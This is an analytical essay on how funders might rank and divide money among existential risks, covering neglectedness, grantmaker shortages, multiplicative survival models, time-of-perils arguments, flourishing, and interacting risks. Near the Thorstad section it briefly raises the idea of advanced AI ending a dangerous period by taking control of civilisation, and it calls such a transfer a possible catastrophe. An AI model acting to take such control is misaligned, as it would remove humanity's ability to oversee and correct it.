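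Founders Pledge prefers to define tractability as the share of a problem that an extra dollar solves, and to treat neglectedness as one factor that affects it. Other factors are political opposition, the incentives for governments and businesses to act, and how many parties have to cooperate. A funder would first rank problems by importance divided by current spending, then ask whether the other factors are strong enough to change the order. The method produces no overall score and will often leave the funder unsure.

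The objection is correct, but it matters less in practice than it might seem. Few people could say how much an extra million dollars would lower the chance of nuclear war, but many could find out what the field spends and roughly guess what doubling it would achieve. A direct estimate is better when one is available. For example, someone considering a survey of dangerous asteroids can estimate how many it would find and how likely those are to hit the Earth, without knowing what the world spends on asteroids.

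*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the formula fails for a problem nobody works on, because any spending would be an infinite percentage increase. The logarithmic model has the same fault, since it divides by S. To limit the error, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. It also warns that neglect is a good sign only if other people have stayed away for bad reasons, since they may have looked at the problem and found nothing useful to do.

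In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that the world spend on each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. Critics complain that he estimates the probability of each risk but not its tractability. He credits the rule to Cotton-Barratt, and the critics traced it to an essay in which Cotton-Barratt offers a similar rule only as a conjecture. The rule does follow from the logarithmic model if d is the same for every risk, because spending in proportion to risk makes r/S equal across risks, and an extra dollar then reduces risk by the same amount on any of them. The rule's main weakness is therefore the assumption that risks are equally tractable.

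That assumption is doubtful for AI and pandemics. 80,000 Hours calls pandemic prevention "unusually solvable" and lists equipment to buy, including protective gear for essential workers and ultraviolet lights to sterilise the air in buildings. Researchers disagree much more about what would keep a very capable AI system under control. If doubling the effort on each risk would remove a share of the pandemic risk more than three times as large as the share of the AI risk, pandemics should get more of the money even on Ord's probabilities.

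*Against neglectedness* gives several reasons why returns might rise at first instead of falling from the start. A young field may need years of groundwork before anyone can tell which projects are promising, and a new organisation may have to show some safe results before it can attempt anything risky. Some work, such as a campaign to eradicate a disease, also brings its benefit only at the end. Cotton-Barratt's model can handle this last case when nobody knows how much work remains, because each extra dollar has some chance of finishing the job.

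The logarithmic formula fails when people know the minimum funding a project needs. Imagine a network for detecting secret nuclear tests that needs 20 stations at $1 million each and is useless with fewer. If the project has $2 million, another million achieves nothing unless 17 million more follows. If it has $19 million, another million completes the network. Under the formula, the next dollar would be worth more when the project has $2 million, but it is actually worth more at $19 million. 80,000 Hours thinks that rising returns are common inside organisations but rare across whole problem areas, except perhaps very small ones.

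### Ranking problems and ranking projects

The framework usually compares whole problems, even though funders pay for individual projects. A problem's rank can therefore change with how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours gives the example of malaria, which looks more pressing than "global health" because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. Similarly, a supporter of better face masks could make them look more urgent than AI safety by comparing them with everything called AI safety, including its weakest projects.

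Cost-effectiveness can also vary more between projects within one area than between areas. 80,000 Hours describes data in which the best health treatments were about 10 times as cost-effective as the average and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Errors in the original analysis exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments were still far ahead after corrections. These figures come from randomised trials, which can't be run on preventing human extinction, so nobody knows how much cost-effectiveness varies among projects to reduce existential risk.

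Even a much smaller spread would affect the choice between dangers A and B. An extra dollar does three times as much good on A as on B if it goes to a typical new project in each field. But if a funder finds a project on B that is five times as good as that field's typical one, and nobody else would pay for it, the money does more good there than on a typical project on A. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* recommends using the same three questions to compare projects within an area. A sensible funder might use them first to decide where to look, and then judge each project individually.

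### When money is not the scarce input

The calculations so far have assumed that a field can turn more money into more work. In AI safety, several funders say they can't give their money away fast enough because too few people can find and assess projects. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) says that a new grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI teams would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he writes, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

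Suppose a fund has $300 million to give this year and eight grantmakers, each of whom can assess $30 million of grants. It can give away only $240 million this year, so an extra $1 million from a donor would just add to the $60 million left over. A ninth and a tenth grantmaker would each let the fund give away another $30 million, but an eleventh would have no money left to grant.

The essay is a job advertisement, which is a reason for some caution. The blogger Scott Alexander challenged it in the comments, naming five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He also noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, brings in temporary evaluators who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and asked why Coefficient can't do the same if that works.

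Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may still lack money because it wants a wider range of donors, because the extra spending would fall below Coefficient's standard, or because nobody has had time to reconsider its case. He also said that new staff would spend much of their time identifying gaps and recruiting people to start organisations to fill them, which takes far more time per dollar than judging applications. He added that founders are scarce too, although grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer.

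His answer explains why more staff would be useful, but it does not show that the money can't be spent until they are hired. Some of it could go to existing groups if the funder accepted a lower standard or checked grants less carefully. Coefficient Giving has moved some way in that direction. By autumn 2026 it had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. It also approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It still says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve.

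Other funders may be even shorter of people. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 70 staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, or about $14 million in expected 2026 grants per person. The figure is about $27 million at Longview Philanthropy and $125 million at the OpenAI Foundation, which has two such staff. 80,000 Hours also says several funders have told it they worry about finding enough grantmakers, though Coefficient is its main funder and the guide's author used to work there. If funding grows faster than the staff to handle it, the shortage will get worse.

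The three-factor formula can miss all this because it uses one number for "resources". In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, a member of 80,000 Hours suggested combining the inputs like this:

effective resources = funding^0.5 × talent^0.5.

If funding quadruples and the number of workers stays the same, an extra worker adds twice as much to effective resources as before, and an extra dollar adds half as much. But if risk falls with the logarithm of effective resources, the extra worker prevents only as much risk as before, because each additional unit of effective resources now reduces risk by half as much. In this model, more money makes workers more valuable only if returns diminish more slowly than that, or if money and labour are harder to substitute for each other than the equation assumes. The shortage of grantmakers looks like an example of money and labour being hard to substitute,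 because a grant can't go out until somebody has decided to make it.

### Personal fit

The value of a year of work depends on who does it, while a dollar is worth the same whoever donates it. According to 80,000 Hours, the best performers in many fields achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. It therefore lets people add up to four points to a problem's score for how well they would suit the work, enough to offset a hundredfold difference between problems.

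An arms control expert might have to choose between working on nuclear war and working on another danger, where the typical extra worker would do three times as much good. With years of experience and contacts in several governments, the expert would be ten times as productive as a typical recruit on nuclear war, but only average on the other danger. They would therefore do 10/3, or about 3.3 times, as much good by staying with nuclear war. The other danger is still the better choice for somebody starting a career with no such advantage. *Against neglectedness* concludes that a ranking for people who do the work themselves should compare combinations of a person and a cause.

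Fit is easy to misjudge. People tend to favour whatever they already do, and 80,000 Hours warns that they underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they could become about a new subject. An expert's tenfold advantage may also shrink as they learn another field, so if they compare jobs only by the first year, they could stay in the wrong one for decades.

The shortage of grantmakers makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether they would suit the job. A former Coefficient grantmaker had said that the organisation wanted fairly senior people, perhaps with six or more years of experience. Muehlhauser partly disagreed, naming four successful colleagues he had hired straight from university or soon afterwards. Another commenter replied that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. One more grantmaker may be very valuable, but applicants can't infer from that how likely they are to get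 the job or do it well.

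## Dividing a budget when every catastrophe must be avoided

A funder who compares risks one at a time overlooks that the value of work on each risk depends on the chance of surviving the others. Preventing an engineered pandemic, for example, achieves much less if AI destroys humanity anyway. If the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe doesn't change the probability of another, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each.

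Because the chances of surviving each catastrophe are multiplied, an improvement that looks smaller can do more for overall survival. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, imagine two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9% looks much less impressive than raising the second to 80%, but it makes the chance of surviving both 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6%, rather than 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. This is because it more than doubles the first chance, while the other improvement exactly doubles the second.

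### The best split

Elga and colleagues work out how to divide a budget T among several risks. Each risk i has a baseline survival probability sᵢ and an "addressability" aᵢ, which is how much a unit of money raises that probability. If risk i receives vᵢ, the chance of surviving everything is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ).

A small extra amount e spent on risk i multiplies this whole product by

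1 + e / (sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ).

The next dollar therefore does the most good on the risk with the lowest sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ. Before any spending, that is the risk with the lowest ratio s/a. Each dollar spent there raises its total, until it draws level with the next lowest. The funder then spends equally on those two until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out. If k risks end up with money, each of them gets

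vᵢ = T/k + (average ratio of those k risks − sᵢ/aᵢ).

Elga and colleagues call the ratio s/a the "complacency" of a risk. It is high when humanity will probably survive the risk anyway, or when money can do little about it.

Suppose two risks have baseline survival probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, and a budget of 1 could raise either probability by 0.4. The ratios of baseline probability to possible gain are 0.4/0.4 = 1 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The first 0.25 of the budget goes to the first risk, which makes the ratios equal, and the other 0.75 is split equally. The first risk therefore gets 0.625 and the second 0.375. Humanity then has a 0.65 chance of surviving each risk, and a 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% chance of surviving both. Splitting the whole budget equally would give 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, only a quarter of a percentage point less. Spending everything on the first risk would give 40%.

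The best choice for one donor can differ from the best split for the whole field. If nobody else were spending anything, a donor with less than 0.25 to give should put all of it into the first risk, even though a field with a budget of 1 should fund both.

Now suppose the first risk has s = 0.90 and a = 0.02, and the second has s = 0.99 and a = 0.005. The ratios s/a are 45 and 198. Spending a whole budget of 1 on the first risk raises its ratio only to 46, still far below 198, so the first risk should get everything. That raises the chance of surviving both from 89.1% to 0.92 × 0.99 = 91.08%, while an equal split would raise it to only 90.32%. Five such budgets would eliminate the first risk, and only then should the second get any money.

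This all-or-nothing answer assumes that every dollar reduces a risk by as much as the one before, which Elga and colleagues accept is usually unrealistic. With diminishing returns, a risk's addressability falls as the easy projects run out, so it makes sense to spread the money again. If half the budget paid for all the good projects on the first risk, and that risk's addressability then dropped from 0.02 to 0.002, the other half should go to the second risk.

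### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people choose well in such problems. In their first experiment, in November 2023, they analysed answers from 783 Americans who finished the task and passed an attention check. Each participant played the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk, and had to divide $100 million among three independent disasters to minimise the chance that any of them happened. Participants saw each disaster's probability and how much it would fall if the whole budget went to that disaster. Each participant worked through six problems from a set of 120, whose best answers varied widely, and explained their choices in writing.

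Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which here ranges from 0, when one risk gets everything, to about 1.10, when all three get equal shares. The optimal allocations averaged 0.83, and the participants' averaged 1.03. The participants' figure may exaggerate how evenly individuals spread their money, because the researchers seem to have calculated it from the average allocation for each problem. If half the participants had put everything into one risk and the other half everything into another, the average would look like an even split between the two.

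The participants also responded too weakly to baseline survival. The researchers fitted a simple rule that gives a risk more money if its addressability is high compared with the others, and less if its baseline survival is high, with a weight for each factor. The weights that best fit the optimal allocations were 2.98 for addressability and 3.63 for survival, while those that best fit the participants' allocations were 2.39 and 0.97. Participants therefore responded about 80% as strongly as they should have to addressability, but only about 27% as strongly to baseline survival.

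The participants' choices did not fit the explanation that they added the survival probabilities instead of multiplying them, because anyone trying to maximise the sum would have put the whole budget into the most addressable risk.

The second experiment, in January 2024, gave the same 120 problems to 1,289 new participants, bringing the total to 2,072. This time the researchers described the effect of money as an increase in the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of a decrease in the chance of it happening. One group of 492 also saw the number by which spending the whole budget on each risk would multiply the chance of avoiding it. That should have made the problem much easier, because the risk with the largest multiplier always has the lowest s/a. However, 59% of the people recruited for that group did not pass the attention check, compared with about a third in the other two versions.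 The people who passed still made choices similar to those in the first experiment.

The new wordings may have made the choices worse. The weight on baseline survival fell from 0.97 to 0.34 in one group and 0.40 in the other, and the correlation between actual and optimal allocations fell from 0.74 to 0.52 in both. Elga and colleagues report no significant differences between the versions, but one of their tests could not have detected any, because it compared mean budget shares. The three shares in each problem add up to 1, so their mean is always a third.

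The researchers suggest that funders should compare complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk that would remain. For the pair of risks with 90% and 99% survival, spending everything on the first leaves an 8.9% chance of catastrophe, an equal split leaves 9.7%, and spending everything on the second leaves 10.4%, so the labels make the best option obvious. This seems a sensible and easy precaution, although the experiments did not test it. The experiments also involved members of the public facing abstract disasters, so they do not show that professional grantmakers make the same mistakes.

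### When the risks are small

Many of the risks in the experiments were far larger than real ones are likely to be. In one example, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving. When Elga presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that multiplying the chances of survival hardly matters when the risks are small. If every risk is 10% or less, a funder can get almost the right answer by adding up the reductions in each risk.

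Elga agreed that the effect is modest in such cases. Suppose the risks are 10% and 1%, so the chances of surviving them are 90% and 99%. Cutting the first risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both by 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 points. The same cut in the second raises it by 1 × 0.90 = 0.90 points. The cut is therefore worth 1.1 times as much on the larger risk. If the larger risk were 20%, it would be worth about 1.24 times as much.

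Addressability can matter far more than survival probability. In the case where the whole budget went to the first risk, each dollar did 198/45 = 4.4 times as much good there. Higher addressability accounted for a factor of 4, and lower survival probability for a factor of only 1.1.

The size of a risk still matters a great deal if effort removes a fixed fraction of it, and working with products adds a small bonus for the larger risk. Ord discusses the bonus in an appendix to *The Precipice* about combining risks, where he explains why larger risks are disproportionately important. For example, independent risks of 20% and 10% make a total risk of

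1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%.

Eliminating the larger risk would cut the total by 18 percentage points, and eliminating the smaller one would cut it by 8. The larger risk is twice as big as the smaller one but 2.25 times as valuable to eliminate. On Ord's estimates, AI is three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics, and eliminating the AI risk would be worth about 3.2 times as much. The difference between these ratios is very small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

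### Surviving every century

The multiplication has larger consequences over time, because humanity must survive each century as well as each danger within it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, explores this with a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the world is

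v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this equals the value of four centuries. At 0.1% it equals the value of 999.

An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century and the expected value of all the later ones, which together come to

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

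The action is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v, whatever r is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. Halving the 20% risk is ten times as likely to save humanity, but the expected future it saves is a tenth as long.

On this model, an action that affects only this century's risk can be worth at most v. That is still enormous, since v covers the lives of everyone in a century. But a grant that lowers the risk by one part in a trillion is worth only a trillionth of v, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

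Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less in a more dangerous world. A one-point cut is worth 0.05v if the risk starts at 20%, but 0.5v if it starts at 2%.

This is compatible with Elga and colleagues' preference for the larger risk, because they compare two risks in the same world, while Thorstad compares a dangerous world with a safer one. In both models, work on one danger is worth more when humanity is more likely to survive everything else, including the dangers of later centuries. If work on AI and work on pandemics would each affect only this century's risk, Thorstad's model doesn't change how the two rank. The model matters more to somebody choosing between work on existential risk and work on a cause such as global poverty.

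Thorstad tests several assumptions that could make reducing risk much more valuable. The first is that each century is worth more than the last, for instance because more people are alive and they live better. If value grows linearly, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, those figures rise to 4.5v and almost 50,000v. Growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk far more for people who think the risk is low.

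Longer-lasting effects help less than one might expect. An action that removed all risk for the next ten centuries would be worth ten times v. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five ninths of v, because humanity would probably still die out fairly soon.

### If the danger passes

Thorstad thinks the best way to defend a very high value is to argue that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to control it. If they get through it, they become much safer. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

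f · v · [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f · r · (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ · V,

where V is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. The first part can never exceed f × v. The second part can be huge, but only if V is very large and humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting until then. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, gives these values for a 10% relative cut in this century's risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century:

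| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The simple model would value the same cut at 0.1v. The cut is worth 1,600 times as much if the dangerous period is short and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, almost all of that gain disappears, because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long.

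A short period of danger also restores the usual reason for worrying more about high risks. If only this century is dangerous, cutting a 20% risk by a given proportion is worth ten times as much as cutting a 2% risk by the same proportion. If several centuries are dangerous, the second part of the formula grows with r only until r reaches 1/N. Beyond that point, the greater chance of extinction in a later dangerous century outweighs the benefit of having more risk to remove now.

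Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough or soon enough, and he finds the argument that growing wisdom will reduce it short on detail. For example, if nations united, they would count the interests of the whole world instead of only their own people's. Since several countries have at least 5% of the world's population, this would make safety at most 20 times as important to them. He thinks risk would have to fall by orders of magnitude more than that could achieve.

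Thorstad takes an economic argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers that most worry people come from new technology. Safety technology can also create risks, as a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they rarely do when most of the benefit goes to other countries and future people.

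These are good reasons not to take a safer future for granted, but they don't show that it is very unlikely. Thorstad also leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by giving control of civilisation to something able to manage the other risks. Anyone who accepts that this is plausible will find his doubts less persuasive, although a permanent transfer of control could itself be an existential catastrophe.

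The future also need not follow either of these simple patterns. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research group Rethink Priorities, uses years instead of centuries as its unit of time and lets risk and value follow any path. It examines in particular how long an action's effects last. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last only until the next government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could protect the Earth for thousands of years.

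In one of Muñoz Morán's scenarios, the annual risk is 0.2229% for the next century (about 20% in total) and 0.01% after that. The universe ends after 10,000 years, and an action halves the risk for the first five years. If every year has the same value, the action is worth about 29 years of human life. If the annual risk stayed at 0.2229% forever, it would be worth only about 2.5 years. The action has the same effect on the risk in both cases, so the more than tenfold difference comes from the long-term forecast.

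Muñoz Morán warns that the common shortcut of multiplying the risk removed by a fixed value for the future works only in a few special cases. For ranking risks, it fails most clearly when one measure's effects last much longer than another's. If two measures cost the same and cut this century's risk by the same amount, but only one also makes later centuries safer, the shortcut would wrongly give them equal value.

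### Survival times flourishing

Survival need not be the only goal. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Total existential risk* repeats a warning from Ord that a funder who looks only at total existential risk would penalise a technology that raises the risk but also brings humanity closer to its potential. AI is his main example.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a report by MacAskill and Trammell, puts both goals into one product:

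value of the future ≈ S × F.

S, for surviving, is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, meaning anything, such as extinction, that would make the future almost worthless. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. A mediocre future that lasted for billions of years would usually count as survival with a low F.

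Forethought uses S = 80% and F = 10% as an illustration. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 to the value of the future, while raising F by one point adds 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, or eight times as much. Elga and colleagues favour the risk with the lowest chance of survival for the same reason. The effect was tiny for two small risks because both factors were close to 1, but here F is far below S.

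Comparing equal percentage-point gains may not be the fairest approach, because F has much more room to improve. Forethought prefers to compare a 1% reduction in each shortfall. On the same figures, reducing the 20% shortfall in survival by 1% adds 0.002 × 0.10 = 0.0002. Reducing the 90% shortfall in flourishing by 1% adds 0.009 × 0.80 = 0.0072, or 36 times as much. Forethought considers estimates from 1.9 to 9,801 times as much reasonable, and its best guess is about 100 times.

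The result depends heavily on F, which depends on what makes a future good. Someone who believes that humanity would probably create a nearly ideal world if it survived might put F at 90%. With S still at 80%, a 1% reduction in the survival shortfall would then be worth more than twice as much as the same reduction in the flourishing shortfall. The model also assumes that the average future is better than no future, because if it were worse, raising the chance of survival would do harm.

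Forethought also argues that a funder who prevents a catastrophe has probably saved a worse than average world. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and F at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and F at 1%. The average F is 10%. But 95% of the catastrophes that a funder might prevent would happen in the badly run world, so the average F in the worlds that the funder actually saves is

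(0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 19%) = 1.9%.

Preventing catastrophe would then be worth about a fifth of what the overall average suggests. Forethought admits that the relationship could also be reversed. For instance, if AI systems can achieve a great deal with little computing power, both the danger of an AI takeover and the value of the best possible future might be higher.

Flourishing could still be much harder to improve than survival. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic on its own, but rules for settling space or granting rights to AI systems would need laws and perhaps treaties. Some people would oppose them for selfish reasons, and early work might turn out to be irrelevant. Forethought guesses that the same proportional increase in effort would solve 10 to 100 times less of the flourishing problem than of the survival problem. But it also thinks flourishing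 is 10 to 100 times more neglected. People already want to stay alive, so money for survival should grow as the dangers become clearer, but few people would pay to influence how a distant civilisation uses the resources of other solar systems.

If these two guesses cancel out, Forethought's estimate of scale implies that an extra dollar would do about 100 times as much good on flourishing as on survival. But Forethought concludes only that the two goals are of roughly comparable priority and that the best portfolio would include substantial work on both. That caution seems right because none of the three estimates rests on much evidence. With S at 80% and F at 10%, the next dollar should go to survival if spending it there would raise S by more than eight times as many percentage points as spending it on flourishing would raise F.

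Forethought's best evidence that flourishing might become easier to improve is the history of work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens. Ten years earlier, both fields had very few jobs or organisations to fund, and they became more practical only after years of research and institution-building. Work on flourishing is at a similarly early stage, so many people who want to help would do better to build skills or savings first. Forethought also expects Coefficient Giving to avoid funding many areas of this work, which would make other donors' money more valuable there.

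## How one risk raises or lowers another

Multiplying the chances of surviving each danger gives the overall chance of survival only if the dangers are independent, and many are not. A war could lead to a pandemic, and a technology that cools the climate could make it harder for people to recover from a war. Funders don't need to trace every such link, but some are strong enough to change where the next dollar should go.

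### Risk factors

Ord calls a condition a risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) notes that such a war might push countries to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones.

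Ord measures a risk factor by how far total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared. Suppose the chance of a great-power war is 30%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe is 15% with a war and 5% without one. The total risk is then

(0.3 × 0.15) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.08, or 8%.

If war became impossible, the risk would fall from 8% to 5%, so war accounts for 3 percentage points. Futures with a war contain 4.5 points of risk, but 1.5 of those points would remain if the same futures were peaceful. This calculation assumes that war causes the extra risk. If bad government makes both war and laboratory accidents more likely, preventing the war would not prevent the accidents.

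Adding these 3 points to a list of risks would count them twice, because the estimates for nuclear war and pandemics already include them. But preventing war is still a separate option for funders. Cutting the chance of war from 30% to 27% would remove 0.3 points of total risk, as much as cutting the chance of catastrophe during a war from 15% to 14%.

### A common cause

War can also make several catastrophes more likely to happen together. Suppose again that the chance of war is 30%. During a war, a nuclear catastrophe and an engineered pandemic each have a 20% chance of happening, independently of each other, and in peacetime neither can happen. Each then has a 6% chance overall. The chance of both is

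0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.2%,

compared with 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% if they had no common cause. The chance of at least one is slightly lower, at 10.8% instead of 11.6%, because the two catastrophes overlap more often.

If either catastrophe alone would destroy humanity, their common cause makes survival slightly more likely. If people could recover from either one but not from both, the common cause more than triples the risk. In the first case, a funder who looked only at nuclear risk would count a 6-point reduction in risk from preventing the war and miss a further reduction of almost 5 points.

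### A cascade: interrupted geoengineering

One disaster can also weaken people's defences against the next. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) gives the example of stratospheric aerosol injection, which cools the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might cost only a few billion dollars a year, but the particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a disaster stops the spraying, computer simulations show temperatures rising by about 2°C per decade, roughly ten times the rate of warming at the time of the paper. The rapid warming continues until temperatures reach the level they would have had without the spraying.

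Any country able to resume the spraying would have a strong reason to. If many countries could take over, only an enormous disaster would stop it for long. Baum and colleagues think that the Second World War would not have been enough, nor would the First World War and the 1918 flu together, because countries such as the United States kept their industrial capacity. A worse pandemic or a nuclear war might be enough.

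The survivors would probably live in isolated farming regions and run short of fertiliser and fuel. People farmed by hand for most of history, so the survivors might manage in a stable climate. But with temperatures rising quickly, they might not know which crops to plant or might lack the seeds, and no climate scientists might be left to advise them. Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction.

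Whether geoengineering is a good idea therefore depends partly on the chance of some other catastrophe, as Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* also argues. Baum and colleagues derive a rule that roughly compares two quantities:

- the chance that climate change alone permanently destroys advanced civilisation
- the chance of a collapse that stops the spraying, multiplied by the chance that rapid warming then makes an otherwise recoverable collapse permanent

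Spraying particles into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, a form of geoengineering, could reduce the existential risk from climate change. But if a societal collapse stopped the spraying, the planet would warm rapidly, which could make the collapse permanent. Geoengineering lowers the total risk if the climate risk it removes is larger than the risk it adds. Ord estimates the existential risk from climate change at 0.1%. If the chance of a collapse that stops the spraying is 5%, geoengineering lowers the total risk only if rapid warming would make fewer than 1 in 50 of these collapses permanent. Nobody knows whether it would, because there is almost no research on how a collapsed society would cope with such warming.

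The rule also assumes that geoengineering doesn't change the chance of a collapse. A cooler world might cope better with a pandemic, but countries might also go to war over who controls the temperature. Two disasters also don't always do more harm together than they would separately. Soot from a nuclear war would cool the Earth while the end of spraying warmed it, although temperatures could then rise quickly as the soot cleared. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (Deogin, 2022), a talk by a researcher studying this combination, suggests that geoengineering might slightly reduce the climatic effects of a nuclear war.

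### An amplifier: AI and biological attacks

AI could make existing dangers worse long before any AI system could overpower humanity. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), which followed an 18-month project with experts from government, industry and universities, concludes that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks and how they interact.

Biological attacks are a clear example. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses "savant" for software that is far better than people at only one or a few tasks. A savant with an expert's knowledge of biology could let many more people attempt an attack. In his model, N people are able to end civilisation, and each has the same independent chance P of doing so in any year. The median time before one of them does is

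ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

If N is 3,000 and P is one in a million, the median is 231 years. If software raises N to 30,000, the median falls to 23 years, even though nobody has become more malicious.

The value of P is a guess, and some of the results are hard to believe. Sotos also tries N = 180,000, roughly the number of people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The median is then 3.8 years. If those figures had been right from 2015 onwards, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until 2026. More likely, few of these people could carry out such an attack, or P is too high. Still, for any small P, having ten times as many capable people cuts the median to about a tenth.

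An AI budget and a pandemic budget can both leave this danger out. Ord's measure can also be used here to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. If an engineered pandemic has a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when attackers can get help from AI and a 2% chance when they can't, AI accounts for 1 percentage point of the pandemic risk. Work that stopped AI models from giving such help would remove that percentage point, so the reduction should count towards the work's value.

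Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe how competition over AI could make countries less willing to cooperate and more likely to fight, and could lead developers to neglect safety. But their paper mostly leaves out ways AI could help people respond to dangers, so it doesn't show whether AI raises the other risks overall.

### A remedy that creates a risk

Some measures that protect against one danger make another worse. Baum and colleagues mention nuclear power, which reduces greenhouse gas emissions but can help nuclear weapons spread. Using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids raises a similar problem, because a policy of doing so could affect the chance of war. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, points out that the explosives may be needed only for the largest and most imminent collisions if other methods of deflection are available.

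Baum thinks the policy would tend to increase total risk, though he has little confidence in this. He was more favourable earlier, writing in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* that a stockpile kept only for asteroids should not, at first glance, interfere with disarmament, and that the idea deserved serious consideration.

The effect on war matters so much because Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 1,000 times his estimate for asteroids and comets. Even if nuclear explosives removed the whole asteroid risk, a 0.1% relative increase in the nuclear risk would cancel the benefit. Grilo's estimates of both risks are far lower, but they give a similar threshold of about 0.4%. Probably no one could measure a policy's effect on nuclear war that precisely.

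Planning a joint asteroid defence could also reduce nuclear risk by improving relations between countries. If it cut that risk by more than 0.1%, the reduction would be worth more than the protection from asteroids. In the meantime, better telescopes are a safer purchase because they give countries more time to agree on a response, as Baum recommended in the earlier article, without requiring new weapons.

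### Whether ranking separate risks is a mistake

Because of such links, some researchers object to ranking risks separately. Deogin imagines a deadly pandemic that spreads through global trade. Countries cut transport to slow it, and the cuts combine with climate change to cause famines around the world. If people could have survived either the pandemic or climate change alone, it makes little sense to ask which one was the existential risk.

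He would instead ask how much each condition contributes to a single overall risk. These conditions include people's vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard itself. For somebody with a peanut allergy, the peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure.

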